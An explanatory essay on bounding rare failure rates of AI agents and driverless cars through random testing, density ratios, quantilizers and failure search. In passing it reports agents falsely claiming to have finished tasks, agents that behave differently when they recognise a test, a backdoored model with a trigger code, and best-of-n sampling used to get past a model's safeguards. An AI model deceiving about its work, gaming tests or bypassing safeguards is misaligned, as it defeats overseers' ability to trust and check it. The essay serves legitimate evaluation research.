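Driving is one of the few fields where predictions about test length can be compared with what happened. In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated for the RAND Corporation how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they were as safe as human drivers. The rates for American drivers were 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles. All the distances below are for 95% confidence.

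| What the test has to show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No higher than the human rate, if the cars have no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate itself, within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| 20% better than people, with an 80% chance of detecting it | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The figure of 275 million miles comes from the rule of three, which divides 3 by the failure rate of 1.09 × 10^-8 per mile. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance and about 500 years to cover 11 billion miles. Google's fleet of 55 cars had driven 1.3 million miles at the time of the study. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not show the cars were safe through test driving alone before releasing them.

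Fleets have since become much larger. Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's project, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) gives a total of 170.7 million up to the end of 2025, so the cars drove more than 90 million miles in the next six months.

Waymo compares its crashes with those of human drivers in the same cities, after adjusting for where its cars drive. It reports 82% fewer crashes with any injury and 95% fewer with a serious injury or death. Human drivers would have had about 58 of these serious crashes over the same distance, and Waymo's cars had about three. With three failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is 7.8/n, where n is the distance driven. This comes to about 0.03 serious crashes per million miles, one-seventh of the human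 rate of 0.21, so chance cannot plausibly explain the gap.

This took far fewer than 11 billion miles because serious injuries are more common than deaths, and a 95% reduction is much easier to detect than a 20% reduction.

The evidence on deaths alone is much thinner. Waymo's comparison counts deaths together with serious injuries. At the national rate, 271.3 million miles of human driving would produce about three deaths, so the fleet has only just driven far enough for a record without any deaths to be meaningful evidence. The national rate is also a poor benchmark because it includes motorways and country roads.

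The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, also found a reduction when it examined about 50 million miles. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the result as 1.28 crashes per million miles for the robotaxis, against 4.06 for people. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* summarises an earlier analysis of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles, which found 92% fewer bodily injury claims than among drivers in general and 90% fewer than among drivers of the newest cars.

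These figures all describe particular places and conditions. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) say that the cars keep to urban roads the company has already mapped, and Waymo says that its cities get no appreciable snow. Washington (2026) reports in *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments* that the Institute considers the data promising but narrow, and that insurers want to know more about the severity, causes and repair costs of crashes before they price automated miles differently.

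The overall average also hides large differences between types of crash. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) describes a 2025 study of Waymo's first 56.7 million miles, in which collisions between vehicles at junctions fell the most. In Waymo's current figures, injury crashes of this type are down 96%, but rear-end injury crashes are down only 48%.

As Kalra and Paddock predicted, most of this evidence came in after the cars were already carrying passengers. Developers of other agents may also get most of their evidence only after deployment.

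### Repeated runs of the same task

So far, every episode has used a newly drawn task. But writing tasks for an agent is expensive, so testers often write fewer and run each one several times. Running 1,000 tasks ten times each gives 10,000 episodes, but these provide less information than running 10,000 different tasks once each.

Repeated runs of the same task provide less information than independent episodes, and the loss depends on the correlation ρ between runs. For a rare failure, ρ is roughly the chance that an agent that has failed a task once will fail it again on the next run. With m runs per task, the variance of the average is 1 + (m − 1)ρ times that for independent episodes. If ρ is 0.5 and m is 10, this factor is 5.5, so the 10,000 episodes provide as much information as about 1,800 independent ones. If the test finds no failures, the rule of three then gives an upper limit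 of 0.17% on the failure rate, instead of 0.03%. Over 10 million episodes of use, that limit allows up to about 16,500 failures instead of 3,000.

A simple case shows where the information goes. Suppose some tasks are bad, and the agent fails on half of its runs of a bad task and never on any other. Ten runs will almost certainly expose a bad task, so a clean test shows that none of the 1,000 tasks is bad. By the rule of three, up to 0.3% of all tasks may still be bad, and the failure rate may be half of that, 0.15%. (The formula gives a slightly different answer because it describes the variance of an average.)

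Adding more repeats of a task doesn't help much, because the task never counts for more than 1/ρ independent episodes, which is two when ρ is 0.5. The brittle agent described earlier always fails on certain cases and never on others, so ρ is 1 and repeats add no information. For the erratic agent, which can fail anywhere, ρ is close to zero and a repeat is as good as a new task. A tester who doesn't know which kind of agent it is should run new tasks instead of repeats where possible.

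Different tasks can also be correlated if they share a template. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (Lia and Dipta, 2026) introduced BackDrop, a benchmark with 3,678 test environments built from 618 tasks, which are variations on 206 scenarios. This design suits its purpose of comparing the same task under different conditions, but someone using BackDrop to put an upper bound on a failure rate could not use n = 3,678 in the rule of three.

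### Graders that miss failures

The calculations also assume that the grader (the program, model or person that decides whether an episode was a failure) is always right. If it catches a share s of failures, a clean report supports only p < 3/(s × n). A grader that misses half the failures doubles the limit, and the 10,000 clean tests are then compatible with 6,000 failures in use.

False alarms from the grader can make rare failures look much more common than they are. Suppose an agent fails once in 10,000 episodes and the grader wrongly flags 1% of good ones. A test of 10,000 episodes will produce about 100 false alarms and one real failure, so the measured failure rate will be about 100 times too high. People can check the flagged episodes by hand, but this takes work and will not find the failures that the grader missed.

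Lia and Dipta's benchmark shows how an episode can pass and still contain a failure. They took tasks from AppWorld, a simulated world of nine apps, and added everyday hazards. In one, somebody other than the user asks for a change the user does not want. In another, an action returns an error that leaves it unclear whether the action went through. AppWorld's own grader checks the final state of the apps to determine whether the agent did the task. An extended grader also checks the agent's messages and action log for seven kinds of failure.

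Suppose an agent tries to book a ticket and gets an error. It should check whether the booking exists before trying again. If it retries without checking, and the first attempt had failed, the user ends up with one ticket and the agent can pass. The extended grader still flags the run, because retrying without checking would buy two tickets if the first attempt had gone through despite the error.

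The extended grader also checks for agents that report success on an unfinished task or claim to have done something they never did. Across 16 models, it flagged this in 27.4% of runs without planted hazards and 61.4% of runs with all the hazards planted. A grader that relied on the agent's own account would miss many of these false claims.

Lia and Dipta tested the extended grader on 21 runs whose outcomes they knew, and it classified all of them correctly. By the same reasoning as before, 21 correct answers support only the claim that its error rate is below 13%, even if the runs were a random sample of those it will grade. Two language models that read whole runs agreed with its flags at least 95% of the time. This is good enough for the benchmark's main result, that the average pass rate falls from 69.5% to 31.3% when all the hazards are present, but it would not be good enough for measuring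 a failure that happens once in 10,000 episodes.

A tester can estimate s by planting known failures and counting how many the grader catches. But the planted failures include only those somebody thought of, and the grader is probably worse at recognising others. If the grader is a language model similar to the agent, it may also do badly on the same cases, just as the separately written programs failed together.

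A run should also count towards n only if the failure being tested for could have occurred in it. If the hazard is a line in an email, an agent that never opens the email has not been tested against it. BackDrop therefore records how often each planted text reaches the agent.

### The case for random testing

Despite these limits, random testing has an advantage that no list of hand-picked cases can match. Its estimate of the failure rate is unbiased, meaning that it is right on average for the distribution the tester draws from. (Use may follow a different distribution, which needs separate treatment.)

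The 3/n limit also applies to the combined rate of all failures that the grader would recognise, including kinds that nobody had imagined. If the grader finds no failure in 10,000 random episodes, this combined rate is probably below 0.03%. A tester who checks only a list of 50 known dangers learns nothing about other failures. To detect unforeseen failures, the grader has to judge outcomes broadly, for example by checking whether any data disappeared, and not just look for expected mistakes.

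*TeraSim* (2025) describes a driving simulator that works on this principle, surrounding the car with realistic traffic and letting dangerous situations arise without a script. In about 6,000 episodes, the planning software of Autoware Universe, an open-source driving system, crashed about four times per 1,000 miles, some 2,000 times as often as an average human driver. The simulator gave the software the exact position of everything, so poor perception could not have caused the crashes. The same episodes revealed unknown failures and measured their rate, but only because the software crashed so often. At the human rate of about two crashes per million miles, the simulator would have needed hundreds of thousands of miles to produce one.

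Random testing also takes little effort, because nobody has to work out which cases are worth trying. Duran and Ntafos argued this in *An Evaluation of Random Testing* (1984). They compared random testing with partition testing, in which the tester divides the possible inputs into kinds and tests each kind, and found that random testing was often nearly as good at finding faults. Weyuker and Jeng replied in *Analyzing Partition Testing Strategies* (1991) that partition testing can do better or worse than random testing, depending on where the failures are.

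Suppose an agent fails on 1% of requests and the tester can run 100 episodes. Random testing has a 63% chance of finding a failure. If there are 100 equally common kinds of request and the agent always fails on one of them, testing each kind once is certain to find it. But if the tester uses 50 episodes on a kind that looks dangerous but never causes a failure, and draws the other 50 at random, the chance of finding a failure is only 40%, which is worse than drawing all 100 at random.

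A safe way to divide the tests is to give each kind of request a share equal to its share of use. The chance of finding a failure is then never lower than with purely random testing, and it is higher if the kinds fail at different rates. The estimate of the overall failure rate also remains unbiased.

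## How to bound the worst case by the average

A random test measures an average, such as the cost per episode or the share of episodes that fail. Under some assumptions, this average limits the cost of any single case, or how much the average can rise when the agent faces different cases. The weakest assumption is that cost is never negative, which holds for every agent here but gives a very loose limit. Tight limits need stronger assumptions, which hold for some mathematical functions but hardly any agents.

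### With no assumption except non-negative cost

Let P(x) be the probability of case x and L(x) its cost. The average cost is the sum of P(x) × L(x) over all cases. No term in this sum is negative, so no single term can exceed the total. Therefore P(x) × L(x) is at most the average, and

L(x) ≤ average cost / P(x).

The records agent costs $5.60 on average, and the request that makes it delete live data has a probability of one in 10,000. That request can therefore cost at most about $56,000, and it actually costs $50,000.

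The limit is close here because the deletion accounts for most of the average. For rarer cases it quickly becomes too high to be useful, but no better limit exists without further assumptions. For example, if an agent can meet a million equally likely cases, and one costs $1 million while the rest cost nothing, the average cost is $1 and the worst case is a million times the average.

Real agents can face far more than a million cases. If each word in a 20-word request had a one in ten chance of following the words before it, the whole request would have a probability of 10^-20. Even with an average cost of one cent, this request could then cost up to 10^18 dollars. Grouping requests gives a more useful bound. If a kind of request makes up 1% of use, its average cost is at most 100 times the overall average. But this limits only the group's average, so a single request in it could still be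 ruinous.

Markov's inequality limits how often high costs occur, without requiring the probability of any particular case. If a share s of episodes cost at least t each, they contribute at least s × t to the average, so s is at most the average divided by t. For the records agent, at most 0.011% of episodes can cost $50,000 or more, and the true share is 0.01%. At most 11% can cost $50 or more, and the true share is 1%.

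Both limits depend on the true average, which includes the rare failures. A test of 1,000 episodes would probably contain no deletion and give an average of about 60 cents. From that average, Markov's inequality would give an upper limit of 0.0012% on the share of episodes that lose $50,000, about one-eighth of the true rate. The tester needs a known maximum cost to avoid this mistake. If the company restricts the agent so that no episode can lose more than $1,000, and a test of 1,000 episodes costs nothing, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.3% on the share of costly episodes. The true average is then at most $3.

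### When use differs from the test

Now let P(x) be the probability of case x in the test and Q(x) its probability in use. The density ratio is Q(x)/P(x). If it is at most B for every case, then

average cost in use = sum of Q(x) × L(x) ≤ B × sum of P(x) × L(x) = B × average cost in the test.

For example, if the dangerous clean-up request comes up five times as often in use as in testing and nothing else becomes more common, B is 5. The average cost in use is then at most $28, and the actual figure is about $25.60. The same limit applies to failure rates, because a failure rate is an average in which each failure counts as 1 and every other episode as 0. If 10,000 test episodes without a failure support a failure rate below 0.03% in testing, and B is 20, they support a rate below 0.6% in use.

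An opponent who can present the same case every time raises its probability from P(x) to 1. B is then 1/P(x), which gives the same limit as for a single case. KataGo's ring weakness is a milder example. Dangerous rings arise in fewer than 0.1% of ordinary games, and the adversary steers every game towards one, so B is at least 1,000. Losing every game with a dangerous ring would add less than 0.1 percentage points to KataGo's ordinary loss rate. Multiplying 0.1% by 1,000 gives 100%, so the limit allows KataGo to lose every game to the adversary, and it lost 97.3% of them.

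No finite B exists if a case can occur in use but not in the test, as with the agent that deletes accounts correctly for 300 customers and wrongly for 40,000. The calculation also assumes that L(x) is the same in both settings. An agent that recognises tests and behaves differently in them breaks this assumption, even if the requests have the same distribution.

A weaker limit may still hold if a few cases have large ratios. Suppose the ratio exceeds N in only a fraction δ of episodes in use, and no episode can cost more than M. Those episodes add at most M × δ to the average cost in use, and the rest add at most N times the test average. With N = 5, δ = 0.1% and M = $50,000, the records agent would cost at most $28 + $50 = $78 per episode on average.

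Researchers often measure the difference between two distributions by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the mean logarithm of the density ratio over cases in use. *The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studies the gap between a language model and its training text. It proves that the share of cases with a ratio of N or more is at most the KL divergence divided by (ln(N) − 1). A divergence of 0.1 therefore allows up to 1.7% of cases to have a ratio of 1,000 or more. If each of those cases could cost $50,000, they could add about $850 to the average cost per case, so a low KL divergence is not much protection here.

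The problem is worse when costs have no known maximum. Suppose an agent causes a $1 million loss once in a billion episodes, which adds a tenth of a cent to its average cost. A new version causes the same loss once in 100,000 episodes, which adds $10. The density ratio for this loss is 10,000, but the KL divergence is below 0.0001 because the loss is still rare.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove a general version of this result in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. A quantity is heavy-tailed if its extreme values become rarer more slowly than any exponential curve. For any such quantity, there is another distribution with an arbitrarily high average and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the original. If the tail is light, a small divergence keeps the average close to its old value. Kwa and colleagues studied rewards in training, and the two reward models they tested seemed to have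 light tails. This is not evidence about the costs of agent failures, which could easily have heavy ones. The tail also matters in *Estimating Unbounded Density Ratios* (2025), where the tail of the density ratio determines whether a low error in one setting carries over to another.

### Small changes multiply over an episode

The distribution of episodes also changes when a developer updates the agent. The probability of an episode is the product of the probabilities of the agent's actions and of the environment's responses. If the environment has not changed, its probabilities cancel in the density ratio, leaving the product of the ratios for each action.

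If a new version is at most 1.05 times as likely as the old one to take any given action, it can be up to 1.05^200, or about 17,000, times as likely to produce a given 200-step episode. If the old version cost one cent per episode, the new one could cost up to $173. To keep the ratio for the whole episode below 10, the developer would have to keep it below about 1.012 at each step.

The failure becomes 17,000 times as likely only if each of the 200 actions leading to it becomes 5% more likely. Random changes to these probabilities would tend to cancel out, but training could raise all 200 if the failure also earned a high reward.

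*Breaking the Curse of Horizon* (2018) named this problem the curse of horizon while discussing how to estimate one agent's performance from another agent's episodes. The variance of the ratios is also a problem there. In a worked example from *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the variance of the episode ratio is 2.8 after four steps, 256 after 16 and 5.8 billion after 64.

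The product is unnecessary if the cost of an episode is a sum of costs that each depend only on the agent's current state and action. The average cost then depends only on how often the agent takes each action in each state. For example, if a new warehouse robot makes each movement in each location at most three times as often as the old one, its average collision cost is at most three times as high, however long it works. These frequencies are hard to obtain because developers usually don't know the environment's probabilities. The method also helps little with a language-model agent whose state includes the whole conversation, because such states hardly ever recur, so the ratio for a state is again a product over all the steps that led to it.

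### Quantilizers

Developers can also design an agent so that its density ratio has a limit. In *Quantilizers: A Safer Alternative to Maximizers for Limited Optimization* (2016), Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies risks from AI, proposed one such design, the quantilizer. A quantilizer starts with a base distribution over actions, such as how often a human employee would take each one. It ranks the actions by expected usefulness, then picks at random from the top fraction q in proportion to their base probabilities.

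An action outside the top fraction q has probability zero, and one inside it has its base probability divided by q, so that the probabilities add up to 1. No action is therefore more than 1/q times as likely as before, and the average cost is at most 1/q times that of the base behaviour. As MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains, this limit is ten times the base behaviour's average cost when picking from the top 10%, and 100 times when picking from the top 1%.

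Suppose employees choose a certain disastrous action once in a million decisions, and the quantilizer wrongly ranks it as the most useful. With q = 0.01, the quantilizer takes this action at most once in 10,000 decisions. An agent that always takes the top-ranked action would take it every time.

The quantilizer is also the most useful design that keeps to this limit on cost. A design that must keep to the limit whichever actions turn out to be costly cannot make any action more than 1/q times as likely, because that action might be the only costly one. The quantilizer does the best it can within this constraint by giving the top-ranked actions as much probability as the limit allows.

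Language-model developers use a similar method called best-of-n, in which a model writes n responses and a scoring program picks the best. A response can be picked only if it is among the n samples, so best-of-n makes it at most n times as likely. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) derives the exact probability. If F is the chance that a random response scores no higher than a given one, and G is the chance that it scores lower, the given response is picked with probability F^n − G^n. For a top-scoring response with a base probability of one in a million, best-of-100 gives almost exactly one in 10,000, so the n-fold limit can't be tightened much.

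Users can also apply best-of-n to get harmful responses, and Beirami and colleagues mention that other researchers use it to get past a model's safeguards. Someone who samples 10,000 responses and keeps the most harmful can raise a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful response to about 1%.

Taylor's limit is relative to the base behaviour, so using it requires knowing how often that behaviour fails. For the limit to guarantee a failure rate below one in 10,000 with q = 0.01, the base behaviour must fail less than once in a million episodes. Showing this takes 3 million episodes without a failure, whereas testing the quantilizer directly would take only 30,000. The limit is therefore most useful when a company already has a long record of the base behaviour, such as years of work by its employees.

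The proof also assumes that benefits cannot cancel out costs. Suppose half of an employee's ordinary decisions have a hidden benefit of $1 million and the other half a hidden loss of $1 million. The average effect is zero, but if the decisions that look best happen to be the harmful ones, a quantilizer with q = 0.5 will lose $1 million every time. MIRI names this as a weakness of quantilizers. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, proves that if hidden effects can be arbitrarily good or bad, only exact imitation of the base behaviour has any guarantee.

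Repeated decisions cause a further difficulty, related to the curse of horizon. If an agent picks from the top half of actions 20 times in a row, a particular sequence can become 2^20, or about a million, times as likely. This matters when the harm comes from a combination of actions, such as turning off the backup and later deleting the database. If the harm from separate decisions simply adds up, the total at most doubles. The developer could rank whole plans instead of single actions, but finding a plan in the top millionth would then mean drawing about a million plans from the base distribution.

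Carey tested quantilizers on two control tasks and a pinball game, each with a flawed reward. The quantilizers learned by imitating the human episodes that scored highest on that reward. Other agents learned to maximise it and did badly at the real task. For example, a simulated hopping robot rewarded for leaning forward leaned forward and fell over.

The quantilizers beat the maximising agents in all three tasks, but they did much better than plain imitation only in the hopping task, and only with q = 0.01. In the other two tasks they did somewhat worse than imitation. The theory's guarantee applied only to the pinball game. The poor result there does not refute the theory, because the guarantee limits harm but does not imply an improvement on imitation, and the trained networks only approximated true quantilizers.

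The most serious problem for powerful agents is that developers have to approximate the trusted person's behaviour. They can't observe the probability that the person would take each action, so they train a model to imitate the person. Suppose the person would never disable the backups, but the imitation gives this a probability of one in 10,000 because nothing in its training data rules it out. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 could raise that probability to one in 100. This is within its limit of 100 times the imitation's probability, but the density ratio relative to the person is infinite because the person's probability is zero.

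Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, analyse this problem for agents whose training penalises KL divergence from an imitation of people. An ideal imitator must remain uncertain about what people would do in a situation that has never arisen before. Cohen and colleagues prove that an agent can exploit this uncertainty once something new happens, pursuing nearly the highest possible reward at a small KL divergence, however safely the imitated people behaved.

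More training data helps extremely slowly, because simple new events keep occurring. When Cohen and colleagues trained a language model in this way, it did exploit the imitation's uncertainty. They describe the results as bad but not catastrophic. They suggest an imitator that asks for help when it is unsure, although the ideal version would require too much computation to build.

*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) gives a method for choosing the limit on the density ratio from data. The user has a safe agent, a new agent that might be better, and a tolerance for the average rate of harm. The method reweights the safe agent's past episodes to estimate the harm at each possible limit. It starts with a tight limit and loosens it as long as the estimate plus a safety margin stays within the tolerance. When the agent runs, it draws actions and rejects some of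 them to stay within the chosen limit.

The method worked in simulated molecule design, where moderate limits improved the results because the agent wasted fewer attempts on molecules that nobody could make. The guarantee holds only if the loss has a maximum and the environment doesn't change, and it covers only average harm. It also depends on a finite sample of the safe agent's episodes, and a thousand episodes are too few to show that a new agent fails less than once in a million.

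### When similar cases have similar costs

The limits so far don't depend on how cases relate to each other. In some tasks, a small change in the starting conditions changes the cost only slightly, so one test gives an estimate of the cost in many similar, untested cases.

Suppose a test case for a robot consists of d settings, such as the starting angles of its joints, each scaled to run from 0 to 1. Suppose also that changing every setting by at most s changes the cost by at most K × s. A tester divides each range into ten equal parts and tests the middle of every cell in the resulting grid. Every possible case then has a tested case that differs from it by at most 0.05 in each setting, so the worst-case cost is at most the highest cost in the test plus 0.05 × K.

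With two settings this takes 100 tests. With ten settings it takes 10^10, or about 317 years at one test per second.

Smoothness also lets the average limit the worst case. If the worst case costs M, every case within a distance of M/(2K) costs at least M/2. When cases are uniformly distributed, at least (M/(2K))^d of them lie that close, even if the worst case is in a corner. The average is therefore at least (M/2) × (M/(2K))^d. Solving for M gives

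M ≤ 2 × (K^d × average)^(1/(d + 1)).

The table uses K = 1 and an average cost of one millionth.

| Settings | Tests on a grid with spacing 0.1 | Highest possible cost of the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.002 |
| 2 | 100 | 0.02 |
| 5 | 100,000 | 0.2 |
| 10 | 10 billion | 0.57 |

The worst case is at most 2,000 times as bad as the average with one setting, but can be 570,000 times as bad with ten. This is because, with ten settings, a region of bad outcomes can be fairly wide in every direction and still fill a tiny share of the space.

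Most agents aren't smooth in this sense. A walking robot either catches its foot on a step or doesn't, and the account-deleting agent goes from harmless to disastrous when the customer list passes 1,000 records. Text is even less smooth. "Delete the test data" and "delete the latest data" differ by only two letters but ask for different data to be deleted. Even if an agent is smooth, the tester has to know K, and estimates from tests can be too low because the steepest change may lie between two tested points.

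### Failures that depend on a few conditions

A random test with no failures can support the claim that an agent never fails, if any failure would depend on few enough conditions. Suppose each case is a string of independent bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, and at most d yes-or-no checks on single bits decide whether the agent fails. The choice of each check may depend on the answers to earlier ones.

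If the agent can fail, some sequence of at most d answers leads to failure. A random case gives those answers with probability at least 2^-d, so the failure rate is either zero or at least 2^-d. By the rule of three, about 3 × 2^d episodes without a failure rule out any failure with 95% confidence. That is about 3,000 episodes for d = 10 and 3.3 trillion for d = 40. The number of episodes needed doesn't depend on the total number of bits in a case, even if there are thousands.

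Suppose a failure requires five independent conditions at once. If each holds in half of episodes, all five occur together in one episode out of 32, and 96 clean episodes are enough. If each holds in one episode out of 20, all five occur together in one out of 3.2 million, and the tester needs about 9.6 million clean episodes.

A tester who controls the test environment can avoid this by setting each condition with a coin toss. If five of 50 on/off settings together cause the failure, 96 random combinations have a 95% chance of triggering it at least once, even if the tester doesn't know which five matter. Because the test makes unusual combinations far more common than they are in use, its failure rate is not an estimate of the rate in use.

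This limit stops being useful when the agent's decision depends on many bits at once. Suppose somebody has tampered with a model so that it misbehaves only when a request contains a certain 12-character code, where each character can be any of 64 symbols. Checking the code takes 72 bits even if its position is fixed, so the tester would need about 10^22 episodes. Ordinary neural networks combine thousands of input values in each decision, and nobody knows a useful value of d for them.

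### When simple inputs are the most likely

Quicksort is slow on sorted lists, which almost never arise by chance but are very easy to describe. Li and Vitanyi (1992), in *Average case complexity under the universal distribution equals worst-case complexity*, show that the worst inputs of every algorithm are also easy to describe. If the easiest inputs to describe are the most likely, the average running time is of the same order as the worst.

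An input is easier to describe when the shortest computer program that prints it has fewer bits. An input whose shortest program has k bits gets a weight of 2^-k. A program that prints the numbers from one to a million in order might need 200 bits. Most random orders of a million items need about 18.5 million bits, so the sorted list gets far more weight than any of them.

The proof works by describing the worst input. For any algorithm and input length, a program can run the algorithm on every input of that length, time each run and print the slowest input. This could take longer than the age of the universe, but the proof depends only on the program's length. The program needs to contain only the algorithm, the input length and a few fixed instructions.

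The bits for the input length don't affect the result, because they reduce the weight of all inputs of that length by about the same factor. If the algorithm and the fixed instructions take a bits, the worst input therefore has at least about 2^-a of the total weight at its length. Running times can't be negative, so the average is at least this share times the worst running time. The worst running time is therefore at most about 2^a times the average. For a given algorithm, this factor is the same for every input length.

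*When Average Case is the Worst Case* (2004), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, explains that if the worst inputs form a small set, they have a short description and so get more weight. Li and Vitanyi note that the proof works for memory use as well as running time. It would also work for the cost of an agent's mistakes if a program could simulate the agent and calculate that cost.

This does not lead to a practical test, for two reasons. The first is that no program can calculate the weights. To find the shortest description of an input, a program would have to run all shorter programs and check whether any prints that input. Some of those programs never stop, and no general method can identify all of them.

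The other reason is the size of the factor 2^a. For a small algorithm that takes 1,000 bits to describe, it is about 10^301. An agent built on a neural network with a billion 16-bit numbers may take 16 billion bits to describe, if its numbers can't be compressed. The factor then has 4.8 billion digits. With a factor that large, the bound wouldn't rule out any disaster, even if the average cost were far too small to measure.

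*Time-Bounded Universal Distributions* (Antunes and Fortnow, 2005) studies a version of the universal distribution that a computer can sample from. An input's weight counts only the programs that print it within a set time, so the sampler can toss coins to write a program, run it for that time and use whatever it prints. Under an assumption that many complexity theorists would find plausible, this distribution gives every input nearly as much weight as any other fast sampling program does.

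A program that is fast on average over all such distributions can still be very slow on some inputs, but only on those with a short description that takes a long time to carry out. The slowest input in the proof by Li and Vitanyi may be one of these, since its short description involves trying every input. Ordinary users and simple software are unlikely to produce such an input, but an opponent who searches for a long time might.

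Li and Vitanyi argue that real inputs often come from simple processes, so an average over purely random inputs can be misleading. This is a reason to include regular cases in a test, such as empty files, sorted lists and records that are all identical, but it doesn't determine how many are enough.

### Programs that can correct themselves

Manuel Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld showed in *Self-Testing/Correcting with Applications to Numerical Problems* that good average performance guarantees good performance on every input for some mathematical functions.

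Their simplest example is a linear function, which satisfies f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y). If we work with the numbers from 0 to 999 and keep only the last three digits of every sum and product, multiplying by 7 is linear. Suppose a program P does this multiplication correctly for 99% of inputs but gives a wrong answer for the input 500.

To find f(500), the user picks a random number r and calculates P(500 + r) − P(r). If r is 123, the program returns 361 for 623 and 861 for 123. The difference is −500, which becomes 500 after adding 1,000. This is correct because 7 × 500 = 3,500, which ends in 500.

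The method works for every input x. Since r is uniformly random, x + r is too, so each of the two calls to P has at most a 1% chance of being wrong. Both are right with probability at least 98%, and then P(x + r) − P(r) = f(x + r) − f(r) = f(x). This turns a program with a failure rate of p on random inputs into one that fails with probability at most 2p on any input, including those an opponent chooses. Repeating the calculation with new values of r and taking the majority answer reduces the chance of failure further, to about 0.12% with three repetitions and 3 in 100 million with 11.

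The user still has to know that P is right on most inputs. Linearity also helps with this, because a tester can check whether P(x + y) = P(x) + P(y) for random pairs without knowing any correct answers. The tester then needs a few more checks to make sure the linear function is the right one. Warmbrand (2003), in *A Guide to Self-Testing/Correcting Pairs*, explains how to make both the test and the correction as reliable as the user wants with a modest amount of computing time.

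Self-correction requires replacing a difficult case with cases that each look like ordinary random ones, then recovering the answer from their results. Agents' tasks rarely allow this. A user could reword a request to clean up test data in 20 ways, but the live database would still be connected in all of them. Similarly, rotating or reflecting a Go board gives up to eight equivalent positions, but any ring of stones remains in all of them.

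Taking the majority result across reworded versions of a request can help with an erratic agent, but it does little for a brittle one that fails on every version. Correcting errors is even harder when actions have lasting effects. A program can cancel an unwanted term by subtraction, but an agent that deletes a database in one of its attempts cannot cancel the deletion that way.

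## How to search for failures

A tester can search directly for requests that make the records agent delete live data, rather than wait for one to come up by chance. The tester writes clean-up requests, connects the agent to a copy of the live database, and keeps changing the details until data disappears. One confirmed deletion proves the failure exists, but an unsuccessful search does not rule it out.

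The hit rate of a search is the share of attempts that end in failure, and it does not measure how often the agent fails in ordinary use. If 40 of the tester's 200 requests lead to a deletion, the hit rate is 20%, but the agent still deletes live data in only one in 10,000 ordinary episodes. A more skilful tester would raise the hit rate without changing the failure rate in ordinary use.

The same caution applies to Petri, a tool from the AI company Anthropic that uses one language model to test another. *Petri 2.0* (2026) explains that a model's absolute score for a behaviour depends on how many of the test scenarios could plausibly produce it, a number it describes as "largely arbitrary". The scores can rank models tested on the same scenarios, but they can't predict how often any of them will misbehave in use.

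### What the search changes and what guides it

Most searches vary the test case, for example by changing the shape of a track or the wording of a request. A search can also change how other actors behave, as in the attacks on Go programs. Both approaches suit a brittle agent. If the agent is erratic, the tester can keep the case fixed and search through the actions the agent might take.

The search also needs a signal, a number that shows which attempts came closer to failure. The deletion in the earlier example requires five independent conditions, each with a one in 20 chance, so all five hold in only one random case out of 3.2 million. If the tester can see which conditions hold, they can redraw one condition at a time and keep it once it holds. Each condition then takes 20 attempts on average, so all five take about 100. A tester who sees only whether data disappeared gets the same result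 from every attempt until all five conditions hold, so they still need about 3.2 million attempts on average.

For an agent trained on rewards, the reward can guide the search for failures. Kohli, Dvijotham and colleagues (2019) describe two such methods in *Identifying and eliminating bugs in learned predictive models*. One looks directly for starting conditions with a low expected reward, and the other learns from past episodes which conditions are likely to cause failure. With these methods, they found failures in minutes that random testing would have taken days to find or missed entirely.

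Finally, the tester has to decide which cases count as realistic. An unrestricted search for a walking robot's failures might start the robot upside down, which would teach the tester little. The tester can keep each setting within a range, exclude cases below some probability, or have a person or a model reject implausible ones. A strict rule saves time on irrelevant failures but may also exclude the unusual cases that the search was meant to find.

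### Simple mazes that defeat a good navigator

Searching for failures can give very different results from random testing. *Uncovering Surprising Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning via Worst-Case Analysis* (Ruderman, Everett et al., 2018) tested agents that have to find a goal in a three-dimensional maze they see from the inside. Such agents had recently matched human players on average in mazes generated by a program. The researchers searched for maze layouts in which the agents did badly. They found some in which the agents failed to reach the goal at all, and some of these mazes were surprisingly simple.

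Kohli and colleagues report that the agents were unlikely to fail in most mazes but almost certain to fail in a small fraction of them. Random sampling almost never produced a maze where failure was likely.

The agents more likely failed because they had learned habits that suit the layouts the maze generator usually produces than because the search had built mazes too hard for anyone. When the researchers removed many of the walls, which should make a maze easier, the failure probability stayed high. They did the study to find out whether biases in the usual mix of mazes lead to agents that fail despite a good average.

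The failures also carried over to other agents, including some with considerably different network designs. A tester can search for failures on an agent that takes little compute to run, then try those cases on one that takes more. A second agent may also be a poor backup for the first, because both may fail on the same cases, as separately written programs tend to do. But one agent may fail on a case that another passes, so it is still necessary to search on the agent that the company plans to use.

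### Searching through the agent's own choices

A maze search changes the agent's environment. BOA, a search that Lin and colleagues built for language-model agents, instead keeps the request fixed and explores what else the agent might have done. It represents these possibilities as a tree that starts at the request.

BOA has the agent's model write up to ten different continuations of the request, each four tokens (words or parts of words) long. It then extends these continuations in the same way, building a tree in which each path is one way the reply could go. When a path contains a tool call that works, the environment runs it and returns the result, and BOA starts a new tree from there. BOA counts a tool call that doesn't work as safe because it has no effect.

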